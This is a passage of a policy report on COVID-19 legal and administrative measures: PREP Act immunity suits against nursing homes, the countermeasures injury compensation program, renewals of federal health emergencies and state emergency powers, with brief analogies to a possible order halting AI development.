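Nursing homes then focused their arguments on willful misconduct claims. In *Saldana v. Glenhaven Healthcare* (2022), the family's complaint included a California claim called "willful misconduct", but the Ninth Circuit still found no complete preemption. The home argued in its Supreme Court petition, Glenhaven (2022), that the Third and Ninth Circuits disagreed on the point. The Court declined to hear the case that November.

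The argument came closest to succeeding in *Schleider v. GVDB Operations* (2024), an Eleventh Circuit case over a death at an assisted living facility in Florida. As an alternative to negligence, the family alleged that the operators disregarded an obvious risk, in words close to part of the PREP Act's definition of willful misconduct. The majority still sent the case back to state court. The American Health Law Association reported that a dissenting judge thought those allegations gave the federal court jurisdiction over the whole suit.

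Some homes also asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears appeals in PREP Act willful misconduct cases, to rule that they were immune from negligence suits that trial judges elsewhere in the country had refused to dismiss. The court held that it can hear such appeals only from the federal trial court in Washington, according to Justia's summary of *Christopher Beaty, Jr. v. Fair Acres Geriatric Center* (2022).

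### Decisions on immunity itself

Whether the act bars a claim has depended on what the defendant did with a product. Homes have generally lost when families accused them of doing nothing. The Nevada Supreme Court held in *The Heights of Summerlin, LLC v. Dist. Ct. (Crupi)* (2024) that the act does not cover a "lack of action or treatment". One trial judge in the state had found the same facility immune in August 2022, and another had refused to do so two months later. These conflicting rulings give some support to the defense lawyers' warning about a patchwork, although the state's highest court resolved the conflict.

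Officials who rationed a scarce product have had more success claiming immunity. In *Maney v. Brown* (2024), Oregon prisoners sued because the state had given correctional officers priority over them for vaccines. The Ninth Circuit held the governor and the state health director immune.

Defendants have also won when a product helped cause the injury. In March 2026 the Indiana Supreme Court ruled for a hospital whose COVID-19 patient developed a fatal bed sore while immobilized on a ventilator. The court relied on state immunity laws as well as the PREP Act, according to WIBC's *Indiana Supreme Court Upholds COVID-19 Immunity for Hospitals*. The Nebraska Court of Appeals reached the same result in April in a nearly identical case. Reagan finds these decisions promising for nursing homes but concedes that neither involved a nursing home or the kinds of countermeasures that nursing homes commonly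 use. The decisions do little to help a home accused of failing to provide masks to its staff.

A defendant also has to prove a causal link between the countermeasure and the injury. In the Oklahoma Supreme Court's *Austbo v. Greenbriar* (2025), a widower alleged that a nursing home had let his wife become dehydrated and malnourished and develop skin wounds during an 18-day stay. The home and her doctor argued that they had used thermometers, protective equipment and breathing treatments. The court assumed that these were covered countermeasures but found no evidence connecting them to her injuries, so it revived the suit. Bloomberg Law's *Pennsylvania Home Care Firm Denied Immunity Ruling in Covid Suit* (2025) reports that a Pennsylvania appeals court similarly refused to end a case against a home-care agency before trial, partly because nobody had established whether its employee used protective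 measures.

### State immunity laws and New York's repeal

Many states created their own immunity in the spring of 2020, by statute or governor's order. The Nevada Supreme Court lists orders in Michigan, Illinois, New Jersey, Connecticut and Arizona that protected health care facilities. Nevada's order named only individual professionals, so The Heights of Summerlin could not use it. The federal trial judge in *Maglioli* observed that New Jersey issued its order because the PREP Act did not cover failures to take precautions. If the nursing homes' reading of the PREP Act had been obvious in 2020, states would have had less reason to create their own immunity.

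New York's law was among the broadest. Governor Andrew Cuomo signed it on April 3, 2020, as part of the state budget, and it applied to care from March 7 onward. It protected hospitals, nursing homes and their staff if they acted in good faith and the pandemic response had affected the patient's care. It made exceptions for gross negligence, recklessness and intentional harm, but decisions resulting from a shortage of staff or equipment did not fall under these exceptions. In August 2020 the legislature narrowed the law for future care, so that it no longer covered efforts to prevent infection, and in April 2021 the legislature repealed it.

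The repeal did not help most of the families who had wanted it. New York appeals courts have held that it does not apply to care given before the repeal, and the state's worst wave of nursing home deaths came in the spring of 2020. KFF Health News' *Nursing Homes Wield Pandemic Immunity Laws To Duck Wrongful Death Suits* describes the case of Trever Schapers, whose 90-year-old father fell ill in a Queens nursing home and died in May 2020. She sued in 2022, a year after the repeal, and appealed after a judge dismissed the case under the repealed law.

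Other New York families have got further in court. In December 2025 an appeals court found it too early to declare a Bronx home immune (Ferrarin, 2025, *Court Nixes NY Nursing Home's Win In COVID Immunity Suit*). A court also let a suit against a Manhattan home continue because the home had not established its immunity (New York Courts, 2026). But in July 2026 a Brooklyn appeals court ruled for a home after finding that the family's allegations did not amount to gross negligence (Mealey's, 2026, *N.Y. Panel Reverses Ruling Denying Dismissal Of COVID-19 Gross Negligence Claim*).

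Results in other states depend on each law's wording. Kentucky's shield covers only suits arising from COVID-19, not every injury during the emergency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Top Court Clarifies Covid Immunity in Nursing Home Suit* (2025). Oklahoma's shield requires evidence that the provider's response to the emergency affected the particular patient. Iowa's law protected a home that had allegedly ignored federal infection-control advice, because the family could not show recklessness or willful misconduct, according to the American Health Law Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rejects COVID Wrongful Death Action Against Nursing Home* (2026).

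Nobody appears to have measured whether these laws changed residents' care or the number of claims families brought, though New York's protection for care given before April 3 cannot have encouraged that care. The main argument for the laws was that homes could not buy masks or hire nurses at any price in April 2020, and should not pay for shortages they did not cause. That argument is persuasive for the first months, but homes had also shut out visitors. Relatives could not see how staff were treating residents, and the threat of a lawsuit was one of the few outside pressures left on homes.

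### What the fight over courts cost

An order sending a case back to state court normally cannot be appealed. But a defendant can appeal if it claims to have acted under a federal officer, and since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, the appeals court must then review all of its other arguments for removal to federal court. Nursing homes with a weak federal officer argument could therefore also appeal on complete preemption.

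| Case | Resident's death | Appeals court ruling on removal | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Saldana*, California | April 2020 | February 2022 | 22 months |
| *Martin*, Illinois | May 2020 | June 2022 | 25 months |
| *Schleider*, Florida | May 2020 | October 2024 | 53 months |
| *Holman*, Alabama | Mid-2020 | January 2025 | About 54 months |

None of these rulings decided whether a home had been careless. Meanwhile witnesses forgot details, staff moved on and some elderly spouses presumably died. The homes paid lawyers for years to pursue an argument that no federal appeals court appears to have accepted, and doing so delayed the state rulings on immunity that they needed. They may still have gained from the delay, since a family facing years of appeals has reason to settle for less. The Eleventh Circuit reminded trial judges that they can order a defendant to pay the other side's costs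 for a frivolous removal. The argument was probably not frivolous in 2020, before any appeals court had ruled and while HHS was moving toward the homes' position, but it was much weaker by 2023.

Two gaps in the statute caused much of the trouble. Congress granted immunity for losses "relating to" a product's use but did not mention failures to use it. It also created an "exclusive Federal cause of action" for willful misconduct but did not specify what happens when a defendant raises the immunity against an ordinary negligence suit in state court. One sentence addressing each gap would have prevented most of the litigation over removal.

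A compliance shield for AI companies could cause the same kind of dispute. Suppose it covered every loss "relating to" a halt order, and a company obeyed the order but left the halted model's weights poorly secured. If someone stole the weights and used them to do harm, the company could claim that its carelessness related to the halt.

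## Compensation for countermeasure injuries, 2010 to 2026

The PREP Act took away most people's right to sue over a covered countermeasure and gave them the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) instead. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), part of HHS, runs the program and began accepting claims in October 2009. By June 2026 people had filed 14,152 claims over COVID-19 products, and HRSA had paid 60 of them.

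### How a claim works

The injured person can apply, and so can the survivors or the estate of someone who has died. GAO's *Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation*, published in December 2024, sets out the steps:

1. The claimant sends HRSA a request form or a letter of intent within one year of receiving or using the product.
2. HRSA staff check the date, the product and the paperwork. If medical records are missing, the claimant has 60 days to send them or state an intention to do so. Otherwise HRSA closes the claim.
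3. A doctor, nurse practitioner or other medical reviewer compares the records with the scientific literature and drafts a recommendation, which a second reviewer checks.
4. Government lawyers review the file, and the program's managers decide.
5. A successful claimant documents expenses, and HRSA works out the payment.
6. A claimant who disagrees has 60 days to ask for reconsideration but cannot submit new documents. A panel from outside the program advises a senior HRSA official, whose decision is final. No court can review it.

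The claimant never gets a hearing.

The one-year filing limit runs from the day of the dose, even if symptoms or a diagnosis come later. HRSA did not ask the National Academies to review the evidence on COVID-19 vaccine injuries until September 2022. By then the deadline had passed for anyone whose last dose was before September 2021. People could protect their claims by sending a letter of intent early, but only if they knew about the program and already suspected the vaccine. Canada and Singapore allow three years, Switzerland at least five and Sweden ten.

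The injury must also be serious, which generally means that it warranted a hospital stay or caused a significant loss of function. The claimant must then show with "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the product directly caused it. Falling ill soon after a vaccination is not enough. However, HRSA presumes that the product caused the injury if the injury is listed on an official table and symptoms began within a set period. The pandemic influenza table, for example, lists Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often causes paralysis, for the H1N1 vaccine. HRSA has no table for COVID-19.

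The program covers medical expenses, part of lost wages and a death benefit for survivors. It pays nothing for pain and suffering, and generally pays only what health insurance and other sources have not. A well-insured person can therefore be seriously injured and receive very little. HRSA (2025) lists a payment of $30.93 for a case of Guillain-Barré syndrome. In another 14 claims, HRSA accepted the injury but paid nothing because the claimants had no eligible expenses.

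### The older program for routine vaccines

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) in 1986, after lawsuits had driven some manufacturers of childhood vaccines out of the market. It now covers 16 types of vaccine, including those for measles, polio and seasonal flu. HRSA administers this program too, but special masters, who work much like judges, decide the cases at the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. The table draws mainly on GAO and on KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026).

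| | CICP | VICP |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | One year from receiving or using the product | Three years from the first symptom of an injury |
| Standard of proof | Direct causation, on compelling scientific evidence, or an injury on a table | Preponderance of the evidence, or an injury on a table |
| Damages | Unreimbursed medical costs, part of lost wages, a death benefit | Medical costs, lost wages, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, $250,000 for a death |
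| Lawyers' fees | The claimant pays | The program usually pays, even if the claim fails |
| Appeals | One reconsideration inside HRSA | A judge of the Court of Federal Claims, then a federal appeals court; a civil suit is sometimes possible afterwards |
| Funding | Money that Congress appropriates | A 75-cent excise tax on vaccines, paid into a trust fund that held $4.66 billion in September 2025 |

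The rule on lawyers' fees probably affects results more than it seems to. A lawyer collects medical records, finds an expert and turns away hopeless cases, but most people with a CICP claim worth a few thousand dollars cannot sensibly hire one.

### Claims and payments

The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) received few claims before the pandemic. GAO counted 491 in the program's first decade, most of them filed in the year after the H1N1 vaccination campaign. Nobody filed a claim in fiscal year 2016. The program received 4,721 claims in fiscal year 2021 and 6,156 in fiscal year 2022.

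The next table gives counts as of June 1, 2026, from HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), and percentages calculated from those counts.

| | All claims since 2009 | COVID-19 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 14,760 | 14,152 |
| Decided | 8,004 | 7,407 |
| Found eligible | 149 | 109 |
| Paid | 90 | 60 |
| Decided, as a share of claims filed | 54% | 52% |
| Paid, as a share of claims decided | 1.1% | 0.8% |
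| Paid, as a share of claims filed | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The share of decided claims is the fairer measure, because HRSA has not yet decided the other 6,745 COVID-19 claims. Of the 109 people it has found eligible, 45 were still waiting for it to work out their benefits.

A few large payments account for most of the money. By June 2024 HRSA had paid about $6.5 million, of which $419,000 went to 14 people injured by COVID-19 products. It later paid $5.9 million for one case of a rare clotting disorder linked to a COVID-19 vaccine. By March 2026, according to KFF, the total exceeded $13 million for 81 claims, but 60 of those claimants had received less than $10,000 each.

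As of June 2024, claims that went through medical review had taken an average of 24 months to decide, and those that failed the initial check had taken an average of 14 months. These averages leave out the 10,341 claims that were still pending, so the typical wait was probably longer.

### Whether the denials were wrong

A payment rate below 1 percent looks damning, but most of the denials had nothing to do with whether the product caused the injury. HRSA gives these reasons for the 7,298 COVID-19 denials:

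- The claimant did not send the medical records that HRSA had requested (2,944).
- The claimant missed the filing deadline (2,633).
- The evidence did not meet the standard of proof, or the person had not suffered a covered injury (1,457).
- The program did not cover the product, or the claimant had not specified one (264).

HRSA therefore considered the medical question in roughly 1,566 claims, including the 109 it accepted, and found about 7 percent eligible. That rate is still low, but it is a much better measure of how strictly the reviewers judge the evidence.

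Even a rate of 7 percent could be correct. Americans had received more than 670 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine by May 2023, so many people were bound to fall seriously ill by coincidence in the weeks after a dose, and they could file a CICP claim without a lawyer or an expert. KFF calculates that people filed about 16 CICP claims per million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, compared with 2.6 VICP petitions per million doses of routine vaccines. Some of that difference may reflect real injuries, but public suspicion of the COVID-19 vaccines must explain part of it.

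The VICP's much higher success rate is also a poor benchmark. The VICP compensated about 85 percent of the petitions it resolved from June 2024 to November 2025 (Pearlman 2025, *Report from the Department of Justice*). But HHS had conceded only 592 of those 1,452 cases, and most of the others ended in settlements, which do not establish that a vaccine caused the injury. The VICP's table also includes shoulder injuries from badly placed injections, which are fairly easy to prove.

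None of this shows that HRSA decided claims correctly. It publishes little about its reasoning, and no judge reviews its decisions. By July 2024, reconsideration panels had upheld 389 of the 392 decisions they reviewed, but they could not consider new documents, and most requests concerned deadlines and paperwork. Independent doctors could test HRSA's decisions by reviewing a sample of the denied medical claims, but nobody appears to have done this.

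The stronger complaint is that HRSA denied many claims without assessing them medically. About three-quarters of the COVID-19 decisions were denials for lateness or missing records. Some of those claimants were probably hurt by a vaccine or drug, and the PREP Act barred nearly all of them from suing over the injury.

### Why the backlog grew

HRSA officials blamed the backlog on the number of claims and a lack of resources. The program had four employees when the pandemic began. Until September 2021 every claim came by mail, and typing each one into the computer system took 20 to 30 minutes. Congress did not appropriate money directly to the program until fiscal year 2022, after thousands of claims had arrived. HRSA then hired 32 people, and the program went from 91 decisions in fiscal year 2022 to 1,177 in 2023 and 1,924 in the first ten months of 2024.

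Sweden also had a surge of claims, but its program already had contracts for extra medical reviewers. A Swedish official told GAO that the program hired them quickly and kept its average processing time steady. An order halting widely used AI systems could also injure many people at once, so a fund to compensate them would need money and reviewers arranged beforehand.

More staff could not make up for the shortage of scientific evidence on the new products, so reviewers had to determine causation claim by claim. HRSA started developing a COVID-19 injury table in February 2022, but the National Academies did not deliver their review until April 2024. HRSA planned to propose the table in November 2024 but missed that date.

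Missing records have become the main reason for denial. Between June 2024 and June 2026, HRSA's denials on this ground rose from 500 to 3,081 across all products. Such denials made up 57 percent of its decisions in those two years, so HRSA has reduced the backlog largely by closing incomplete files. Some of these claimants may never have had a serious injury, and others had probably moved, died or given up by the time HRSA wrote to them. Sweden lets claimants authorize its compensation program to collect the records itself, which would be easy to copy.

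HRSA has decided roughly 2,300 claims a year since mid-2024. At that pace, it would clear the remaining 6,756 claims around mid-2029.

### Lawsuits against the program

Claimants cannot appeal individual decisions to a court, so some have challenged the program as a whole. Reason's *Lawsuit* describes a suit by React19, a group for people injured by COVID-19 vaccines, and several people whose claims HRSA had rejected. The plaintiffs called the program a "kangaroo court" that offers nothing close to due process.

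Judges have dismissed several such challenges without deciding whether the program is fair. In September 2025 a federal court in Louisiana ruled that five people who said a vaccine had injured them lacked standing, because striking down parts of the PREP Act probably would not solve their problems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Covid-19 Vaccine Patients Denied Bid to Invalidate Emergency Law* (2025). Mealey's (2025) reports that a Louisiana federal court similarly reasoned that declaring the immunity unconstitutional would not bind the parties in a later suit against a manufacturer.

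More than 200 people sued HHS in Washington, D.C., over the standard of proof. Their relatives had died on ventilators or after treatment with drugs such as hydroxychloroquine and remdesivir, and they alleged that HHS was requiring them to prove that the treatment was the sole cause of death. Such a rule would defeat almost any claim for a patient already gravely ill with COVID-19. Judge Amir Ali dismissed the case in February 2026 because the families had not shown that HHS had adopted the policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Defeats Lawsuit Over Covid-19 Injury Compensation Policy* (2026). The families appealed in March, according to Mealey's (2026).

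Other plaintiffs want to use the VICP instead. Paul Brundage, who attributes a clotting disorder to a COVID-19 vaccine, sued to make Secretary Kennedy add the vaccines to that program. The judge dismissed the suit in September 2025 because adding them would not let Brundage collect unless Congress also taxed the vaccine, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Beats Suit to Cover Covid Shot Injuries in Vaccine Program* (2025). Jeanne Materese has made a similar demand in Florida federal court. In mctlaw's *Plaintiff's Response to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed in April, her lawyers argue that the law leaves the Secretary no choice.

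### Attempts at reform

Congress could make the change that Brundage and Materese sought. On July 14, 2026, Representatives Lloyd Doggett, a Democrat, and Lloyd Smucker, a Republican, introduced a bill to let people file COVID-19 vaccine claims with the VICP. The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act of 2025* (2026), would also:

- extend the VICP's deadline for injuries from three years to five,
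- raise its $250,000 limits for pain and suffering and for deaths to $600,000,
- require at least 10 special masters, where the law now allows no more than eight, and
- increase the excise tax from 75 cents to $2.20.

The bill would leave the PREP Act's immunity in place, so manufacturers would lose little. The Adult Vaccine Access Coalition praised it in September and called for "a fair, transparent compensation system" (AVAC 2026). The bill has not become law, and an earlier version failed to advance in 2022 and 2023.

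The bill would give people with vaccine injuries a hearing and a right of appeal, but might not get them a quick decision. The VICP has received about 1,240 petitions a year since 2015 and already takes two to three years to decide one. If most of the pending COVID-19 claims moved there, they would add several years' worth of work for a court with perhaps two more special masters. The bill covers only vaccines, so the families in the Washington suit, whose relatives received drugs or ventilators, would still have to rely on the CICP.

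HHS can make some changes without Congress. It planned to propose the long-delayed COVID-19 injury table in November 2026 and take comments until January 2027, according to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*, but it does not appear to have published the proposal yet. A table could speed up claims for well-documented injuries such as myocarditis (heart inflammation). Its value depends on which injuries Kennedy includes. He once called the COVID-19 vaccine the deadliest ever made, and listing conditions without good evidence would commit the program to paying for illnesses that only coincided with vaccination.

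In October Kennedy also announced a vaccine injury clinic and payments to doctors who report suspected injuries. CIDRAP's *HHS launches new major vaccine injury initiative* mentions no change to who qualifies for compensation. The research might eventually help claimants prove causation, but probably too late for most of those now waiting.

KFF describes a more ambitious proposal to replace the CICP with a system that would be funded in advance, expand with the number of claims and start automatically in a public health emergency. This would address the program's worst failure in 2021, when it had four employees to handle thousands of new claims. Congress has not advanced the proposal.

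## Renewing and ending the federal emergencies, 2020 to 2023

The COVID-19 public health emergency lasted until May 11, 2023, more than three years after Secretary Azar declared it. A determination under section 319 lapses after 90 days, so Azar and his successor, Xavier Becerra, had to keep renewing the emergency. Congress had made health insurance and food aid for millions of people depend on it, which made it much harder to end.

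### Thirteen renewals

The signing dates below come from ASPR's list of declarations. The renewal documents of January 2021, April 2022, and January and February 2023 state when each new period began. The other start dates come from counting in 90-day steps.

| Renewal | Signed | Secretary | New period began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 21, 2020 | Azar | April 26, 2020 |
| 2 | July 23, 2020 | Azar | July 25, 2020 |
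| 3 | October 2, 2020 | Azar | October 23, 2020 |
| 4 | January 7, 2021 | Azar | January 21, 2021 |
| 5 | April 15, 2021 | Becerra | April 21, 2021 |
| 6 | July 19, 2021 | Becerra | July 20, 2021 |
| 7 | October 15, 2021 | Becerra | October 18, 2021 |
| 8 | January 14, 2022 | Becerra | January 16, 2022 |
| 9 | April 12, 2022 | Becerra | April 16, 2022 |
| 10 | July 15, 2022 | Becerra | July 15, 2022 |
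| 11 | October 13, 2022 | Becerra | October 13, 2022 |
| 12 | January 11, 2023 | Becerra | January 11, 2023 |
| 13 | February 9, 2023 | Becerra | February 11, 2023 |

The ninth renewal ran for 90 days, from April 16 through July 14, 2022, counting both dates. Becerra signed the tenth renewal the next day. The same 90-day count works back to January 27, 2020, the date to which Azar had backdated his original determination.

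Becerra broke the pattern with the last renewal, which took effect two months early, on February 11, 2023. The period it replaced had begun on January 11 and would have run through April 10. The new 90-day period ended on May 11, the date the Biden administration had picked for the end of the emergency.

### The reasons for renewing

When Azar (2021) renewed the determination in his last weeks in office, he cited "the continued consequences" of the pandemic and consultation with public health officials "as necessary". Becerra (2022), in *Renewal of Determination That A Public Health Emergency Exists*, used the same wording under a different president, and Becerra (2023) used it again the following January. None of the three renewals contains a case count, a forecast or a list of the powers HHS still needed, and Section 319 did not require any of these.

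In the final renewal, Becerra (2023) added a second reason, "to allow for an organized and coordinated transition" out of the emergency. That is a sensible reason to delay ending the emergency, but it differs from finding that the disease still presents one.

Ashish Jha, who coordinated the White House COVID-19 response, defended the January 2023 renewal of the public health emergency, saying that there was "still a lot of Covid out there" and that the determination provided tools to fight it, according to the North Carolina Medical Society's *COVID-19 Public Health Emergency Renewed by Biden Administration* (2023). KRDO reported that a new Omicron subvariant was spreading and that average weekly cases had risen 16.2 percent from the week before.

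The HHS Secretary could renew the public health emergency without approval from anyone outside the department. In The Hill's *White House extends COVID-19 public health emergency once again* (2023), an administration official said the Secretary would decide when to end the emergency "based on the best available data and science", and denied that anyone had set an end date. Less than three weeks later, President Biden announced plans to wind the emergency down. The White House was evidently involved in the decision, although the legal power to make it belonged to the Secretary.

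### Programs tied to the determination

The emergency's most expensive link was to Medicaid. The Families First Coronavirus Response Act of March 2020 raised the federal share of states' Medicaid costs by 6.2 percentage points. In exchange, states had to keep people enrolled even if their incomes rose too high to qualify.

States received the higher rate until the end of the quarter in which the emergency ended, so a renewal could secure it for much longer than 90 days. The April 2022 renewal ran until July 14, two weeks into a new quarter, which guaranteed states the higher rate through September 30, five and a half months after the renewal took effect.

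Other benefits also came to depend on the determination:

- Medicare patients could see doctors by video from home, under rules that Congress and HHS had relaxed for the emergency.
- Millions of people received larger monthly food stamp payments.
- Medicare paid hospitals for treating some acutely ill patients at home, under a waiver called Acute Hospital Care at Home.
- Three large relief laws used the determination in provisions on subjects as varied as veterans, telecommunications and military construction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Effects of Terminating the Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) PHE and NEA Declarations* (2023).

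Congress had a good reason to tie some aid to the determination. In March 2020 it did not know how long the pandemic would last, and this aid continued without another vote. The extra unemployment benefits had a fixed end date and ran out that July.

The drawback was that the Secretary could no longer decide whether COVID-19 was an emergency without also affecting who kept their health insurance. KRDO reported estimates that as many as 19 million people would lose Medicaid when the enrollment rule ended. Even if the Secretary had thought in the summer of 2022 that the emergency was over, letting the determination lapse would have meant accepting those losses and the loss of federal money to every state.

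A law on halting AI development could recreate this problem if, for example, Congress paid laid-off data center workers for as long as a halt lasted. The official who judged whether an AI system was still dangerous would also be deciding whether those workers kept getting paid. Congress could avoid this by setting a separate end date for the payments.

### The promise of 60 days' notice

States needed time to prepare for the end of the extra money. Days after the change of administration in January 2021, acting HHS Secretary Norris Cochran wrote to governors that the emergency would "likely remain in place for the entirety of 2021". In the letter, *Public Health Emergency Message to Governors* (2021), he also promised 60 days' notice before HHS ended the determination or let it expire. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Biden Administration Promises Predictability on Future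 Extensions of the Public Health Emergency* (2021) called this "a big deal" because so much aid to families was linked to the emergency.

The promise of 60 days' notice helped states, but it made the 90-day limit less useful as a prompt to reconsider the emergency, because HHS now had to decide within about the first month of each period whether that period would be the last. For the period ending on January 10, 2023, notice was due by November 11, 2022. HHS gave none, so observers knew in mid-November that Becerra would renew in January. Officials cited a rise in cases when he did, and that may have been a good reason to continue, but HHS had effectively committed itself two months earlier.

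Cochran's forecast for 2021 went further, covering the April, July and October renewals before anyone could know what the pandemic would look like on those dates. Those three renewals are hard to describe as fresh decisions, even though HHS could have changed its plan with 60 days' notice and the Delta wave that summer made the forecast look reasonable.

### Separating Medicaid from the emergency

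In December 2022, Congress set separate end dates for several of these programs in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023. The requirement to keep people on Medicaid ended on March 31, 2023, whether or not the emergency determination was still in effect. The extra federal payments to states ended on December 31, 2023, according to Health Systems Facts' *Medicaid Enrollment*, and the larger food stamp payments stopped after February 2023. The law extended the telehealth rules and the hospital-at-home program through December 2024, according to AAMC's *HHS Renews COVID-19 Public Health Emergency Declaration 12th Time*.

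Biden announced the wind-down about a month later. The timing suggests that the law made it easier to end the emergency, since letting the determination expire would no longer cause anyone to lose Medicaid. But Republicans had also just taken control of the House and were preparing votes to end both emergencies, which could also explain the timing.

States then had to check the eligibility of everyone on Medicaid, a process known as the unwinding. About 71 million people were enrolled in Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program in February 2020. Enrollment peaked at 94.1 million in April 2023, according to ACA Signups' *CMS posts enrollment report*. By September 2024, states had removed more than 25 million people and renewed coverage for more than 56 million, according to KFF's *Medicaid/CHIP Monthly Enrollment Tracker*. Total enrollment fell by much less than 25 million because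 other people joined and some of those removed re-enrolled. KFF found that enrollment was still 10 million higher than before the pandemic as the unwinding finished.

States removed 69 percent of those 25 million for procedural reasons, such as not returning a form, without finding that they no longer qualified. Some had probably found other insurance and did not respond. Others had moved during the three years when states did not have to check on them, or did not understand what they had to do. Montana removed 57 percent of the people whose cases it completed, and North Carolina removed 12 percent. The gap partly reflects how well each state could confirm eligibility from its own records. North Carolina also expanded Medicaid during the unwinding.

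The losses among children are the most worrying because children usually qualify at higher household incomes than adults. Joan Alker, director of the Georgetown center, told Fortune (2024) that many more children were losing coverage than before the pandemic. In February 2026, child enrollment was 345,000 lower than in February 2020, according to KFF's *Child Enrollment in Medicaid/CHIP Dropped Below Pre-Pandemic Levels for the First Time* (2026).

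Total enrollment had fallen to 72.9 million by July 2026, about 2 percent above its starting level. Part of the recent decline comes from a change in counting rather than from the unwinding. CMS's *April 2026* (2026), a federal enrollment report, notes that California stopped including people with limited benefits in March 2026 and did not revise its earlier figures.

### How the two emergencies ended

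The national emergency that President Trump had declared in March 2020 ended first. In February 2023, President Biden continued it for another year but planned to terminate it on May 11. Congress passed a joint resolution, H.J.Res. 7, to end it immediately, and Biden signed the resolution on April 10, 31 days before his planned date. The same procedure had failed against Trump's border emergency in 2019, but it worked in 2023 because the president already meant to end the emergency.

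The early end of the national emergency did little harm to hospitals, because the Stafford Act declaration of March 2020 was still in force and kept section 1135 waivers available. Other powers depended on the national emergency itself, including those to call up reservists and change student loan rules. The Congressional Research Service warned that some actions taken under these powers might continue after the emergency ended, so each one needed checking.

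The House had also passed H.R. 382 on January 31, a bill to end the public health emergency on the day it became law, but it was never enacted. If Biden had signed it that week, the December law would have kept the telehealth rules in place, but hospitals using other waivers would have had no time to prepare.

Becerra gave governors 90 days' notice that the emergency would end. He wrote in his letter (HHS 2023) that since the peak of the Omicron wave in January 2022, reported cases had fallen by 92 percent, deaths by more than 80 percent and new hospitalizations by nearly 80 percent. The renewals lacked this kind of evidence. But the figures compare February 2023 with the worst weeks of the largest wave. They do not explain why he chose 2023, because cases had already dropped steeply by the spring of 2022 and he could have cited a similar fall in cases to end the emergency a year earlier.

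The public health emergency determination expired on May 11, 2023. The Title 42 expulsions ended with it, while the PREP Act's liability protections continued under their own declaration. The Center for Homeland Defense and Security counted more than 200 regulatory waivers that the government had allowed during the pandemic, and it was often unclear which would end. Some also depended on funding, another declaration or how an agency interpreted its own authority.

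### The opioid emergency and the 90-day limit

HHS had renewed the opioid emergency 35 times by June 4, 2026, including 27 times since the start of 2020. In June 2025, Kennedy cited "the continued consequences of the opioid crisis affecting our nation" (Kennedy, 2025). His December 2025 and March 2026 renewals are identical apart from the dates (Kennedy, 2025; Kennedy, 2026).

When Kennedy renewed the opioid emergency in March 2025, overdose deaths had fallen 25.5 percent in a year, according to NACo's *HHS renews Public Health Emergency Declaration to address national opioid crisis*, though about 150 Americans were still dying of overdoses every day. That toll justifies a serious response, but it is less clear that HHS needs an emergency declaration to provide one. The department has used the declaration to collect information and to speed up research and trial programs for addiction treatment,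 according to the Partnership to End Addiction's *Opioid crisis emergency renewed by HHS*, and Congress could authorize that work permanently.

HHS may have let the opioid emergency lapse by accident. A renewal was due by January 14, 2020, counting in 90-day periods from October 26, 2017, but the department did not sign it until January 24. No one seems to have noticed any gap. The June 2026 renewal would have run out in mid-September, and it is unclear whether Kennedy signed another.

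On one view, the 90-day limit forces an official to review the emergency regularly and take responsibility for continuing it. The COVID-19 renewals give this some support, because a Secretary had to sign each one, reporters covered it, and the administration had to answer questions about why the emergency was continuing. The opposing view is that renewal became a formality. The repeated wording is consistent with that view but does not prove it, since HHS could have reviewed the evidence carefully and published none of it. Cochran's letter is better evidence that renewal was a formality, because it predicted three renewals.

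The limit has worked well for emergencies that fewer benefits depended on. HHS declared an mpox emergency in August 2022, renewed it once in November and then let it expire. It renewed the Zika emergency in Puerto Rico three times and let it expire in 2017. Falling infections made both decisions easier, but officials also didn't have to end anyone's health insurance.

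## State emergency health laws in the pandemic and the legislative reaction, 2020 to 2026

While the federal emergency declarations made money and waivers available, governors and state health officers closed restaurants, told people to stay at home and required masks. They acted mostly under general disaster laws, even in states that had adopted parts of the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act. From 2021 many legislatures cut these powers back, often by making emergencies expire sooner unless legislators voted to extend them.

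### Which laws governors used

By 2006, 38 states had adopted some provisions of the 2001 model act, as Hodge, Dunning and Piatt recount in the American Journal of Public Health (2023). Every state declared some kind of emergency by the end of March 2020, but only 13 declared a public health emergency. Four of those (Florida, Maryland, New Jersey and Ohio) also declared a general emergency. The other 37 states relied on a general emergency or disaster declaration alone, so at least 25 of the 38 states never declared a public health emergency, the kind of declaration at the center of the model act.

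Disaster laws offered governors more options. They let a governor set aside statutes that got in the way, such as purchasing rules that delayed supplies, and they activated agreements under which states lend each other staff and equipment. Some governors also thought they needed a disaster declaration to get FEMA money.

The choice of law made little visible difference to the first orders. *Following the Science*, a study of stay-at-home orders, found that 42 governors issued one within 19 days. Hodge and colleagues count 45 states in all, while Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, counts 43. The two totals probably differ because some orders were closer to advice.

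New Jersey used a law like the model act. Governor Phil Murphy declared a public health emergency and a general state of emergency on March 9, 2020. The health emergency would lapse after 30 days unless he renewed it, and he kept renewing it until June 2021. He then signed a law that ended it and most of the orders based on it. His own party controlled the legislature that passed the law.

*State Legislative Capacity During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) describes how Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, relied on laws from 1945 and 1976, both older than the model act. The 1976 law required the legislature's approval to extend an emergency beyond 28 days. When the Republican legislature refused a further extension at the end of April 2020, Whitmer ended the emergency and declared a new one the same day. She also invoked the 1945 law, which had no time limit. Three health care providers sued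 because her orders had stopped them from performing nonessential procedures. In October, the state supreme court ruled that she could not avoid the 1976 law's 28-day limit by declaring a new emergency. It also struck down the 1945 law, by four votes to three, because it gave the governor legislative power without adequate standards.

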